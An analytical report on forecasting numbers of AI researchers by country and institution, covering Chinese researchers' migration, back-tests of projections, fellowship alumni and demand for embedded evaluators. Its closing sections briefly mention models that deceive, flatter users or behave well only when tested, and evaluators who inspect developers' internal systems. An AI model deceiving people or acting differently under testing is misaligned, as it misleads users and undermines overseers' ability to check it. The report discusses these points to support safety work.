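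The forecaster should then check which inputs affect the projection most. The next table shows the projection when each input in turn is made worse for Norland by half and the others stay the same.

| Change | Norland staff, year 3 | Norland staff and students, year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,084 | 1,533 |
| Norland loses 12% of its staff a year instead of 8% | 976 | 1,425 |
| Half as many Sudland graduates take jobs in Norland | 1,030 | 1,478 |
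| Half as many Sudland staff move to Norland | 1,058 | 1,507 |
| Half as many new students start in Norland | 1,068 | 1,395 |

The loss rate has the largest effect on staff, because it applies to 1,000 people every year. Halving the intake of students reduces Norland's staff by only 16 within three years, since most of the missing students would still have been studying. After ten years the reduction is about 135. An employer planning next year's hiring therefore most needs an accurate estimate of the loss rate, while a ministry planning for the next decade also needs accurate student numbers.

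The number of probabilities to estimate grows quickly as the model adds detail. A model with two countries and two career stages needs 16, besides the chances of leaving research. One with ten countries and three stages needs 900, and most of those moves are too rare to estimate. Separating universities from companies would double the number of groups. Miserocchi and colleagues could supply some rates for moves between the two, but their data on the shift towards top technology firms cover 2005 to 2020, before the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT.

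The matrix also assumes that everyone in a group behaves alike, whatever their past. But a Sudlander working in Norland is probably more likely to move to Sudland than a Norlander is. If foreigners make up a growing share of Norland's staff, an average loss rate from past years will be too low. Adding country of origin would fix this, but the matrix would then need even more probabilities.

### How many Chinese researchers stayed in America

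The best available stay rate for AI researchers who moved abroad comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), which revisited MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. In that sample, 100 authors had a first degree from China and were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had joined Chinese companies or universities, and three were at institutions elsewhere.

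Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. The count covers all 100 people, whether or not they were still publishing.

With only 100 people, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 79 to 92 per cent. It would be somewhat wider if co-authors tend to make the same choice. The yearly equivalent is the sixth root of the six-year rate:

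*0.87^(1/6) ≈ 0.977*

About 2.3 per cent of the group left each year, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3.9 per cent. Over a ten-year forecast, the central estimate leaves 79 per cent of the group in place, compared with 68 per cent at the highest exit rate and 87 per cent at the lowest.

The yearly figure assumes that people are equally likely to leave in every year, which may be wrong. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, an early-stage website, puts the typical return to China seven to ten years after the PhD. If that is right, many people who were students in 2019 had not yet reached the years when they were most likely to go back. Recent graduates may also leave more often. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a doctoral student at the University of Texas said that about 30 per cent of the AI researchers the student knew went back to China. That share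 falls outside the interval from the 2019 group, though one student's impression is weak evidence.

A headcount also gives every departure the same weight. Of the ten who joined Chinese institutions, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

Sheehan and Zhuang's result doesn't measure new arrivals, because everyone in the group had arrived by 2019. Suppose a country has 1,000 foreign researchers and keeps 97.7 per cent of them each year. After six years, it will have about 1,440 if another 100 arrive every year, or 870 if nobody arrives. In both cases, a follow-up of the original group would show that 87 per cent had stayed.

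Sheehan and Zhuang make the same distinction. They conclude that America has kept the researchers it had, but see signs that a growing share of talented Chinese researchers never leave China. An analyst has to compare new samples with old ones to find out whether that share has grown.

### Results of the 2025 wave

MacroPolo closed in 2025, but others have extended its series. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, used OpenReview profiles to trace 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. *The Economist* had already made its own estimate in *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*. The magazine applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors, according to La Nación's Spanish version of the article, *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*.

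| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 (The Economist) | 2025 (Carnegie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% | 41% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 51% | 57% |

The first two columns come from MacroPolo. The 51 per cent figure comes from VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, a Vietnamese news report on The Economist's article.

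The two 2025 studies differ by six points on first degrees, although both describe authors at the same conference. Chance could explain some of the gap, since the magazine's margin of error is about 4 points if each of its 600 papers counts as one observation. But Carnegie's sample is not random, because it contains only the 40 per cent of authors whose profiles gave a full history from first degree to current job, and they may well differ from the rest. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* notes that the sample over-represents academics. Ma and Yang, who carried out the Carnegie study, say this affects the trend for Europe but not those for America and China.

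Both studies found that more of the authors now work in China than in the United States. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) analysed all the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2024 and 2025 and also found that China had become the largest contributor.

### Back-testing a straight line

The three waves allow a simple back-test. An analyst who had only the 2019 and 2022 results could have drawn a straight line through them and read off a forecast for 2025. Because the waves are evenly spaced, the calculation is:

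*forecast for 2025 = 2 × share in 2022 − share in 2019*

For the American share, this gives 2 × 42 − 59, or 25 per cent. A useful forecast should also be more accurate than simply assuming that nothing will change after 2022.

| | Straight-line forecast | No-change forecast | Result (The Economist) | Result (Carnegie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 25% | 42% | 32% | 34% |
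| Working in China | 45% | 28% | 37% | 41% |
| First degree from China | 65% | 47% | 51% | 57% |
| Average error of the straight line | | | 9.7 points | 7.1 points |
| Average error of no change | | | 7.7 points | 10.3 points |

The straight-line projection correctly predicted that China would overtake the United States but overstated how fast. It forecast a Chinese lead of 20 points, and the actual lead was 5 or 6. Its largest error was for first degrees, where it was 14 points too high by The Economist's figures. Whether it was better than assuming no change depends on which study measured 2025 more accurately.

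A logistic curve through the first two waves gives 55 per cent for China in 2025, much further from the actual share than the straight line's 45. Analysts often use logistic curves for shares because they stay between zero and 100 per cent, whereas the straight line here would reach −9 per cent for the United States in 2031.

The test is also very sensitive to the 2022 figures. Ma and Yang published their own estimates for that year, based on 3,153 authors. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives them as 46.4 per cent for the United States and 27.1 per cent for China, compared with MacroPolo's 42 and 28. Starting from Ma and Yang's figures, the straight line forecasts 34 per cent for the United States and 43 per cent for China in 2025, and the American forecast is almost exactly right. Changing only the 2022 figures therefore makes the method look excellent.

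This is because the formula doubles the 2022 share, which also doubles any error in that share. MacroPolo's margin of error is 7 points for each wave, so the forecast's margin is 7 × √5, or about 16 points. An error of 7 or 8 points is well within that margin, so the test can't show that the trend slowed.

The near-perfect forecast isn't good evidence for straight-line projection either. It combines a 2019 figure from MacroPolo's hand-checked sample with later figures from OpenReview profiles, and some of the errors may have cancelled out by luck. It is also only one forecast of one turning point. OpenReview profiles contain dates, so an analyst could use a single method to build a wave for every recent year and test many forecasts. The early years would need care because they would include only people who later kept a profile.

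### Why a falling share can hide a growing number

If the authors Ma and Yang traced are typical, the number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States rose from about 4,500 in the 2022 wave to about 8,800 in the 2025 wave, even though the US share fell by 12 points. The number in China rose from about 2,600 to 10,400. Much of this growth comes from the conference accepting more papers.

The same arithmetic resolves an apparent contradiction about Chinese researchers in America. Segye Ilbo's *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상*, a South Korean report with the detailed Carnegie figures, says that the share of authors with Chinese first degrees who worked in the United States fell from 31.8 per cent in the 2022 wave to 21.2 per cent in the 2025 wave. But EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* reports that, according to Ma, the share of Chinese-origin researchers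 working in the United States increased.

Both statements can be true if Ma meant the share of America's researchers who come from China. That share rose by about 4 points, to 36 per cent. A smaller proportion of Chinese researchers went to America, but there were many more of them, and the number of authors from other countries grew more slowly.

Carnegie's figures for gains and losses compare where researchers took their first degree with where they work now, so they are not the yearly flows used in a stock-and-flow equation. The study reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers "in 2025" and China a net loss of 1,729. The American figure is the difference between the 3,514 authors who worked in the country and the 1,369 who had taken a first degree there. It includes anyone in the sample who took a first degree in Beijing and moved to California in 1998. Adding 2,145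 arrivals to the American total every year would count the same people repeatedly.

The Economist's figures on returns need similar caution. La Nación reports that in 2019 only 12 per cent of the Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China, and 28 per cent had by 2025. These figures seem hard to reconcile with Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that only ten in 100 went back over the same six years.

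The two studies' results probably differ partly because they cover different people. The Economist's sample includes graduates who finished long after 2019 and people who studied outside the United States. Publishing habits may matter too. Suppose the 41 members of Sheehan and Zhuang's group who worked for American companies had stopped publishing by 2025 and everyone else had continued. The ten returnees would then make up 18 per cent of those publishing in America or China, although they were only 10 per cent of the people. Samples of authors can therefore make returns look more common than they are.

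### Two Chinese researchers for every American one by 2028

The Economist suggested that leading AI researchers based in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continued. Extending its figures by three years supports this. The American share fell from 42 to 32 per cent between 2022 and 2025, so another equal fall would bring it to 22 per cent in 2028. The Chinese share would rise from 37 to 46 per cent, slightly more than twice the American share.

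This method's record is a reason to doubt it. The same calculation made three years earlier would have predicted 45 per cent for China and 25 per cent for the United States in 2025, a ratio of 1.8 to one. The actual ratio was about 1.2 to one.

In Carnegie's data, two changes each account for about half of the growth in China's share of authors between 2022 and 2025. The share of authors with Chinese first degrees rose from 46.3 to 57.4 per cent, and the share of those graduates working in China rose from 56.6 to 68.7 per cent. Foreigners contributed very little to the growth, since only 118 of the 4,174 authors working in China had taken their first degree elsewhere.

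A forecaster can project these parts separately. The table assumes that four shares keep changing at a given fraction of their recent pace: the shares of authors with first degrees from China and from America, and the shares of Chinese graduates who work in each country. It also assumes that other rates stay at their 2025 levels.

| Pace of change, compared with 2022–2025 | China's share in 2028 | US share in 2028 | Ratio |
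|---|---|---|---|
| No further change | 41% | 34% | 1.2 to 1 |
| Half the pace | 48% | 28% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 70% of the pace | 51% | 26% | 2.0 to 1 |
| Same pace | 56% | 22% | 2.6 to 1 |

A ratio of two to one is therefore a reasonable upper-middle estimate. It requires the trend to continue at only about 70 per cent of its full pace. But the trend has limits. At the full pace, 81 per cent of Chinese graduates would work in China by 2028, which is above South Korea's 77 per cent and approaching America's 89. I think a ratio between 1.5 and 2 is more likely than one above 2, though the data are too thin to rule out either.

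Some recent events could speed up the shift. EdexLive notes that American visa limits and cuts in research funding may not show in the data yet, because many authors chose where to study or work years earlier. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has since proposed a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas. China's researchers are also younger. Digital Science, a data company, told The Economist that 47 per cent of them are students, compared with 30 per cent in the West. As in Sudland, many of those students will become staff over the next few years if they stay in research.

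The result also depends on the measure. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes a viral chart that used whole counting and showed China far ahead at another AI conference. Under fractional counting, China had 28.1 per cent and the United States 28.3 per cent. A forecast of two to one should therefore state what it counts, so that it can be checked in 2028.

The next wave of data may be of little use for testing the projection. NeurIPS (2026) has scheduled this year's workshops for 11 to 13 December in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, so there are no data yet on the 2026 authors' careers, and the Chinese boycott could distort the data once they are available.

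### The shortage of scientists that never came

Older forecasts of scientist numbers show how projections can go wrong even when the data are good. In the 1980s, analysts at the National Science Foundation (NSF) saw that the number of 22-year-olds was about to fall. They assumed that a roughly constant share of young people would take degrees in science and engineering, and calculated how far the number of degrees would drop below its recent level. The cumulative gap through 2010 was about 675,000 degrees, which the NSF called a "shortfall".

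The calculation did not estimate how many scientists employers would want, but readers still took it as a forecast of a shortage. An editor's note to Richard Atkinson's *Ominous Statistics Foretell Drastic Shortage Of Scientists* said the foundation predicted that demand would exceed supply by almost 400,000 in 2000. Atkinson, then president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, thought even that might be too low.

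By 1991, a congressional committee was investigating whether political considerations had influenced the prediction (Mervis, *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage*). *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* (West, 1994) reported that a panel of experts had called the study "seriously flawed". The panel said that the shortage, predicted to begin in the late 1980s, had never happened and that many fields had a surplus of trained workers.

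The analysts correctly predicted that there would be fewer 22-year-olds, but they wrongly assumed that the share studying science was fixed and that a fall in supply meant a shortage. Issues in Science and Technology's *What Shortages?* complained much later that politicians and business leaders still spoke of a shortage, although repeated studies had found the supply of American scientists and engineers to be strong and improving. A forecaster could easily repeat the analysts' mistake today by calculating how many fewer Chinese students will start AI doctorates in America and calling the difference a shortage of AI researchers.

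*Prospects for Faculty in the Arts and Sciences* (1989), by William Bowen and Julie Ann Sosa, estimated demand as well as supply. It projected student numbers, retirements and new PhDs, and predicted a serious shortage of professors from the late 1990s. Instead, many new PhDs struggled to find permanent posts. Universities produced more PhDs than expected and gave much of the teaching to part-time and temporary staff. Bowen and Sosa had not modelled how universities would respond when money was short.

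Students respond to the job market too, though with a delay. The economist Richard Freeman described the resulting cycle in the 1970s with a cobweb model. When engineers are scarce, their pay rises and more students choose engineering. These students graduate together about four years later, which pushes pay down again. Fewer students then enrol, and another shortage follows.

Suppose the market needs 1,000 new engineers a year but gets only 800. Pay rises by half the percentage shortage, or 10 per cent, and enrolment changes by 1.6 times as much as pay, rising to 16 per cent above normal. Four years later there are 1,160 graduates. Pay then falls by 8 per cent, and the next group has 872 graduates. The one after that has 1,102. An analyst who drew a straight line through 800 and 1,160 would have forecast 1,520 graduates for the group that had 872.

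Freeman's model assumes that students look only at current pay. In "The Engineering Labor Market", Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen argued instead that students take account of how the market is likely to develop, which would make the swings much smaller. They presented the paper at a National Research Council workshop on improving forecasts of doctoral scientists and engineers, according to a reference list published by the National Academies.

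The disagreement matters for AI because a doctorate takes longer than an engineering degree. If students mostly follow current salaries, those who started in 2024 and 2025 will graduate in large numbers around 2030, whatever employers want by then. If they look further ahead, applications should start to fall before salaries do. A forecaster can compare applications for AI doctorates with advertised pay each year to see which is happening, and adjust the number of new entrants in the model before those students graduate.

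## Projecting alignment and evaluation researchers by country and institution

A doctorate is the slowest of several routes into alignment and evaluation research. The table lists the main ones, with rough durations.

| Route | Time before starting the work | Records | People easily missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD | Five or six years | Thesis databases, papers, OpenReview profiles | Students who wrote their thesis on another topic |
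| Fellowship | Three to six months | Alumni lists, surveys, LinkedIn | Fellows who left the field and lost touch |
| Change of research topic | Months | Publication databases | People whose first safety work is unpublished |
| Job at an AI company | Weeks | LinkedIn, names on system cards | Engineers whose job titles don't mention safety |
| Job at an evaluator or government institute | Weeks, or months with security vetting | Staff pages, job advertisements | Contractors and staff whom the employer doesn't name |

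These routes overlap. Someone who finishes a PhD, spends a summer on a fellowship and then joins a government institute would appear in three sets of records within a year. A forecaster who added up the lists would count that person as three new researchers. It is safer to count people when they start their first paid job in the field and to note how they got there.

### What happened to the fellows

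The fellowships publish more about their alumni than any other route does. MATS, the largest in the available data, places newcomers with experienced researchers, mostly in Berkeley and London. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* counts 446 fellows over four years and states that about 80 per cent of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. According to another MATS announcement, this figure covers only those who graduated before 2025, so it doesn't apply to all 446. The restriction is sensible because recent fellows may still be looking for work.

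An earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), shows more clearly how uncertain such figures are. Of the 72 alumni of the first four programmes who replied, 78 per cent were doing alignment work or internships. Those 72 were 46 per cent of all the alumni, so about 85 people did not reply. The true share would be 36 per cent if all of them had left the field and 90 per cent if all of them had stayed. People who have left are probably less likely to answer a survey about their alignment careers, so 78 per cent is more likely to be too high than too low.

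MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and had the same problem. It received 123 replies, but describes the respondents as "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni" and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Clay looked people up on LinkedIn, so he didn't depend on replies. He collected 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that around 80 per cent were working in AI safety. This gives limited independent support to the MATS figure, because Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and describes the result as directional. His data also include some people who were still on a fellowship, and leave out anyone who didn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, probably including many who left the field.

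Clay's data are more useful for measuring overlap between programmes. He found that 139 of the 647 people (21.5 per cent) had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 had done one afterwards. The alumni totals for the nine programmes add up to 665, so about 18 entries are probably repeats. He also estimated that around 30 people worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Because they still work in AI, a careless coder could easily count them as safety researchers.

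None of this shows how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. One introductory course recorded its participants' work before and after. Of the 342 participants, 18 were already working on AI safety when they were admitted, and 123 were doing so by 2024. A funder needs to know how many of the other 105 would have switched without the course. That number doesn't matter for a forecast if the courses continue, but the forecaster does need to avoid counting the original 18 as new.

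### McAleese's forecast and his later count

McAleese's 2022 headcount included a forecast that can be checked against a later count, which is rare in this field. He fitted an exponential curve to the number of technical staff at the organisations on his list. The curve rose by about 28 per cent a year, reaching 484 FTEs in 2025 and passing 1,000 in 2028. (His conclusion instead forecasts 1,000 in 2030, starting from a broader total of 300 in 2022, which requires growth of only 16 per cent a year.) In 2025 he counted 604 FTEs at active organisations, so the curve's forecast was 20 per cent too low.

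That is a good result for a three-year forecast. A forecast of no change from the 197 FTEs at listed organisations in 2022 would have been 67 per cent too low. But if McAleese had known in 2022 about all the groups that already existed, he would have started from a higher number and made a higher forecast.

The table shows how much the starting point matters. The middle row gives the 2022 staff count for which 28 per cent growth would have been exactly right.

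| FTEs in 2022 at the organisations counted in 2025 | Actual yearly growth to 604 | Result of assuming 28% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 197, as on the 2022 list | 45% | 413 |
| 288 | 28% | 604 |
| 400, if the older groups were already at their 2025 size | 15% | 839 |

The first row gives 413 rather than McAleese's 484 because his fitted curve was already somewhat above 197 in 2022. If the true number in 2022 was close to 400, the starting point was much too low and the growth rate much too high, and the forecast did well because these errors partly cancelled out.

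McAleese's revised estimates for earlier years can't settle the matter. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding. In 2025 he used a simpler model that gives each organisation its present size from the start, which puts 30 people on Google DeepMind's safety team in 2010. This change raised his estimate for 2016 from under 50 to over 100. A commenter who was in the field in 2015 thought the new figure for that year, about 50, was too high and guessed that the real number was at most 30. Inflated early figures make past growth look slower, so the 21 per cent a year that he now calculates is probably too low for the period as a whole.

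### A projection to 2028

The back-test suggests growth of roughly 15 to 45 per cent a year. The projection below starts from 600 technical FTEs in 2025 and uses annual growth rates of 15, 26 and 40 per cent. At 26 per cent, the number of FTEs doubles every three years.

| Yearly growth | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | New entrants needed, 2026–2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 690 | 794 | 913 | 520 |
| 26% | 756 | 952 | 1,200 | 830 |
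| 40% | 840 | 1,176 | 1,646 | 1,310 |

The last column assumes that 10 per cent of researchers leave the field each year, a rate nobody has measured. The MATS figure implies a similar rate if its pre-2025 alumni had been out of the programme for two years on average, since losing 11 per cent a year leaves about 80 per cent after two years. At a 10 per cent loss rate, doubling the field takes 830 new people, 230 of whom replace researchers who leave.

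Whether the field can find 830 people depends more on employers than on applicants. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS programme, which made roughly 120 offers. MATS now runs three programmes a year, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026). If each has 120 places, MATS will train 360 people a year. Based on the bounds from the 2024 survey, between 130 and 324 of them would go on to work in the field. The central projection has 216 people entering the field in 2026 and 343 in 2028, so MATS could supply anywhere from well under half to nearly all of the 2028 entrants. However, some fellows work on policy or biosecurity and would not count as technical AI safety researchers.

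Employers may not be able to hire all the projected researchers. Hiring managers at safety organisations say they have too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, so they mainly hire people who need little supervision. Money alone does not fix this quickly, because becoming a senior researcher takes years.

The starting figure is also uncertain. If McAleese's commenter was right that the true count was 50 to 100 per cent higher, the field had 900 to 1,200 FTEs in 2025 and would reach 1,800 to 2,400 by 2028 at the central growth rate. Neither range includes the academics who work on safety for a month or two a year.

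### Dividing the total by country

McAleese's list gives an estimated number of staff for each organisation but no countries. The simplest approach is to assign each organisation to the country where it has its headquarters, and each academic group to the country of its university. This puts about 360 of the 600 FTEs in the United States and 140 in Britain. The remaining 100 are in other countries or at organisations spread across several.

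To project these numbers, the forecaster has to assume that each country keeps its share:

| | 2025 | 2028 at 15% | 2028 at 26% | 2028 at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 360 | 550 | 720 | 990 |
| Britain | 140 | 210 | 280 | 380 |
| Elsewhere or spread out | 100 | 150 | 200 | 270 |

Only the staff estimates have direct evidence, and many of those are educated guesses from websites. The country of each headquarters is public record, but using it as the workplace is an assumption that would misplace people like Zhao Lan. The growth rates come from a back-test with a wide range of possible results. No evidence supports holding the shares constant, because nobody has counted the field by country with the same method in two different years.

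The figures are even less reliable for countries with few researchers on the list. China has 10 FTEs, all in one group at Peking University, but the list misses many other Chinese groups. China accounts for 12 per cent of safety articles under ETO's broad definition, and if it had the same share of these researchers, it would have 72 FTEs. Using the same growth rate, a forecaster could project either 20 or 144 Chinese researchers for 2028, depending on which of these two defensible starting points they chose.

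Canada also has 10, all at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. LawZero was founded in 2025, so a forecast made in 2024 by applying any growth rate to Canada's total of zero would also have been zero.

### Why projections for single institutions fail

Forecasters can divide the total by institution in the same way. If each institution keeps its share and the field doubles, the British government's AI Security Institute goes from 50 technical FTEs to 100, METR from 31 to 62 and Apollo Research from 19 to 38. These figures shouldn't guide planning, because managers and funders decide how large an institution will be, and one decision can change its size more than years of general growth.

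For example, if the number of technical FTEs in Britain grew by 26 per cent a year, it would rise by about 36 in the first year. Closing the AI Security Institute would remove 50, at least until its staff found other jobs in the field. If the government doubled the institute's budget, that alone could add more than a year's growth.

Company deals can have similar effects. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, an interpretability company, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire has 29 FTEs on McAleese's list and OpenAI has 15. A purchase would have immediately almost tripled OpenAI's total and removed 29 FTEs from the supply of independent researchers, without changing what any of them worked on.

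At this scale, even the dismissal of a few people is noticeable. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. All three were safety researchers, and three people equal a fifth of the 15 that McAleese listed for the company in 2025.

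Classification can change a small total as much as hiring can. McAleese counts about 100 FTEs in evaluation. He puts Goodfire and the 15-FTE non-profit Transluce under interpretability, though both now assess OpenAI's models or its tests. Moving them to evaluation would increase that category by 44 per cent.

### How chance affects small counts

Small groups would be hard to project even if no institution opened or closed, because the number of people entering a field varies by chance from year to year. If ten people independently enter evaluation research in a country in one year, the average over many years under the same conditions could be anywhere from about 5 to 18.

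| People observed entering in one year | 95% range for the underlying yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6–8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8–18.4 |
| 50 | 37–66 |
| 100 | 81–122 |

These ranges come from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. For large counts, the range is roughly the count plus or minus twice its square root. The range is therefore about 20 per cent either way for 100 people and more than 60 per cent for ten.

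At the observed rate of ten entrants a year, a forecaster would expect 30 over the next three years. But the underlying rate is uncertain enough that the expected total could be anywhere from 14 to 55, and chance variation during those years widens the range further. A rise from ten entrants to 15 the next year would also be weak evidence of growth, since two years with the same underlying rate often differ by that much.

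Real hiring is even less predictable because people often arrive together. A professor who moves to another country may bring several students, and a new institute may recruit a whole team at once. If the ten people arrived in five pairs, the analyst has effectively observed five events, and the underlying rate could be anywhere from 3 to 23 people a year. LawZero's ten FTEs came from the creation of one organisation, which gives almost no information about when Canada will get another.

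Combining several years or neighbouring countries narrows the forecast ranges. A European forecast could be reasonable even when separate forecasts for Austria and Denmark would be little more than guesses. But pooling reduces only the error from chance variation, and the Danish government can't use a forecast for Europe to work out how many evaluators it will be able to hire.

### People already in training

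A forecaster can make more accurate predictions about people who have already started on one of the routes, because she can follow them by name. Anyone who will finish an American PhD by 2028 has almost certainly begun it. The forecaster can list students who have published alignment or evaluation papers, look up their expected graduation dates and check each year where they have gone. The unknowns are how many will finish and which jobs they will take.

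Analysts can also track fellows, but only for a short time before they enter the job market. After the current MATS programme ends on 4 December 2026, an analyst could record what each fellow does next and check again after one, two and three years. Clay suggests this kind of follow-up for his own data. It would replace the assumed 10 per cent loss rate with a measured one and show whether people leave soon after a fellowship or gradually.

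For 2028, however, most of the forecast concerns people who are not yet in any training programme. At a 10 per cent loss rate, about 437 of the 600 researchers from 2025 would remain in 2028. The other 763 researchers in the central projection would have joined since 2025. If MATS continues to admit 120 fellows three times a year, it will choose 720 people in 2027 and 2028 whom nobody can identify yet. Many of them currently study other subjects or write software in other industries, such as banking.

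The forecast should give separate numbers for current researchers who will stay, people already in training who will probably join, and people expected from outside. The last number should have a much wider range, and forecasters should update it whenever a fellowship changes its intake. If MATS returned to two programmes a year in 2027, there would be 240 fewer fellows over two years, and a forecaster could include that change as soon as it was announced.

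### New demand from embedded evaluators

Career records don't cover jobs that don't exist yet, and in September 2026 AI companies promised to create some. CNBC reported that Anthropic's chief executive pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive quickly endorsed the idea. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer and examine its training, internal systems and safety procedures, instead of only testing a model from outside. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that executives of six companies then signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

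The embedded assessments agreed so far are small. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will send six people for four months. That is 24 person-months, or two FTEs over a year. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, which OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow with a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. If Transluce also sent six people, the two assessments would add about 1.6 FTEs.

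Critics argue that this is much less than OpenAI promised. Its chief executive had spoken of "employee-like access", but none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The dispute matters for forecasts because broader access would give evaluators more material to examine, and so more work.

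A rough calculation shows how large the demand could become. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from a research centre on AI policy, recommends continuous assessments of at least three areas: how developers monitor their own AI agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether the models are aligned. Suppose all six companies that signed the White House document followed this advice, and each area needed a permanent team the size of Apollo's:

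*6 companies × 3 areas × 6 people = 108 FTEs*

That estimate is slightly more than METR, Apollo and the AI Security Institute had between them in 2025. The numbers of companies and areas come from published documents, but the team size comes from a single pilot and is the least reliable figure. The companies are also not obliged to do this. Actual demand in 2027 could be anywhere from a handful of FTEs to more than a hundred, and analysing past careers would not narrow that range.

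The companies may also hire evaluators from outside the field. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Assuming a quarter of Accenture's money paid for staff at $500,000 a year each, it would support 100 FTEs for the five years. Few consultants would appear in a sample of alignment authors, so demand for evaluators could double while the supply traced from publications hardly changed.

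Independence rules could shrink the pool of suitable evaluators. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture and Anthropic already have a commercial partnership. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, which could delay moves between the company and its assessors. Because people in the field often move between AI companies and the organizations that assess them, a forecaster may have to exclude some capable evaluators from the supply available to a particular company, even if they are looking for work.

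### Annual audits from 2028

Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. This is easier to plan for than a voluntary pledge, because the date is known and the work recurs. If ten developers fall under the requirement and each audit takes as much work as Apollo's pilot, the audits would need 20 FTEs a year, about a fifth of the staff the three evaluation organisations had in 2025.

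Both numbers are guesses, and the type of audit matters even more than its length. If auditors mainly check whether a company has followed its written procedures, accountants and lawyers could do much of the work. If they have to repeat tests of dangerous capabilities, they will compete with METR and the AI Security Institute for the same people. A forecaster should wait for the detailed requirements before estimating how many alignment or evaluation researchers the law will require.

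Students who start a doctorate in response to the audits would finish well after 2028, so the first auditors will have to come from existing employers, short training programmes or other fields. If all of them already work as evaluators, the number of people doing evaluation work will stay the same however many audit jobs there are.

### Automated alignment research

A forecast in FTEs measures research capacity only if a researcher's output stays roughly constant. Recent work by Anthropic casts doubt on that. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could repair ten known failures in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them and used the results to improve the next attempt. They had to improve several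 safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

The agents found a fix for all ten. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in simulated multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the safety gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. Starting the agents with ideas from experienced researchers did not improve the results. In another project, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

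These are a company's results for its own models, but they are strong evidence that agents can do some alignment research well. They apply most clearly to failures that a benchmark can already measure. If a model has learned to behave well only when it is being tested, improving its score may make the problem harder to detect. People still have to identify failures that nobody has measured and decide whether the benchmarks test the right thing.

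The effect on capacity depends on how much of the work agents can speed up. If they make a share *a* of it *k* times faster, total output rises by a factor of:

*1 / (1 − a + a/k)*

Suppose agents do half of researchers' work ten times faster. Output rises by a factor of 1.82, so 600 researchers could do the work of 1,090. However fast the agents became, the factor could never exceed 2, because people would still do the other half at the old speed. But reaching that limit would add as much capacity as doubling the staff, which takes three years in the central projection. An error in the assumed share *a* could easily matter more than the difference between growth of 15 and 40 per cent a year.

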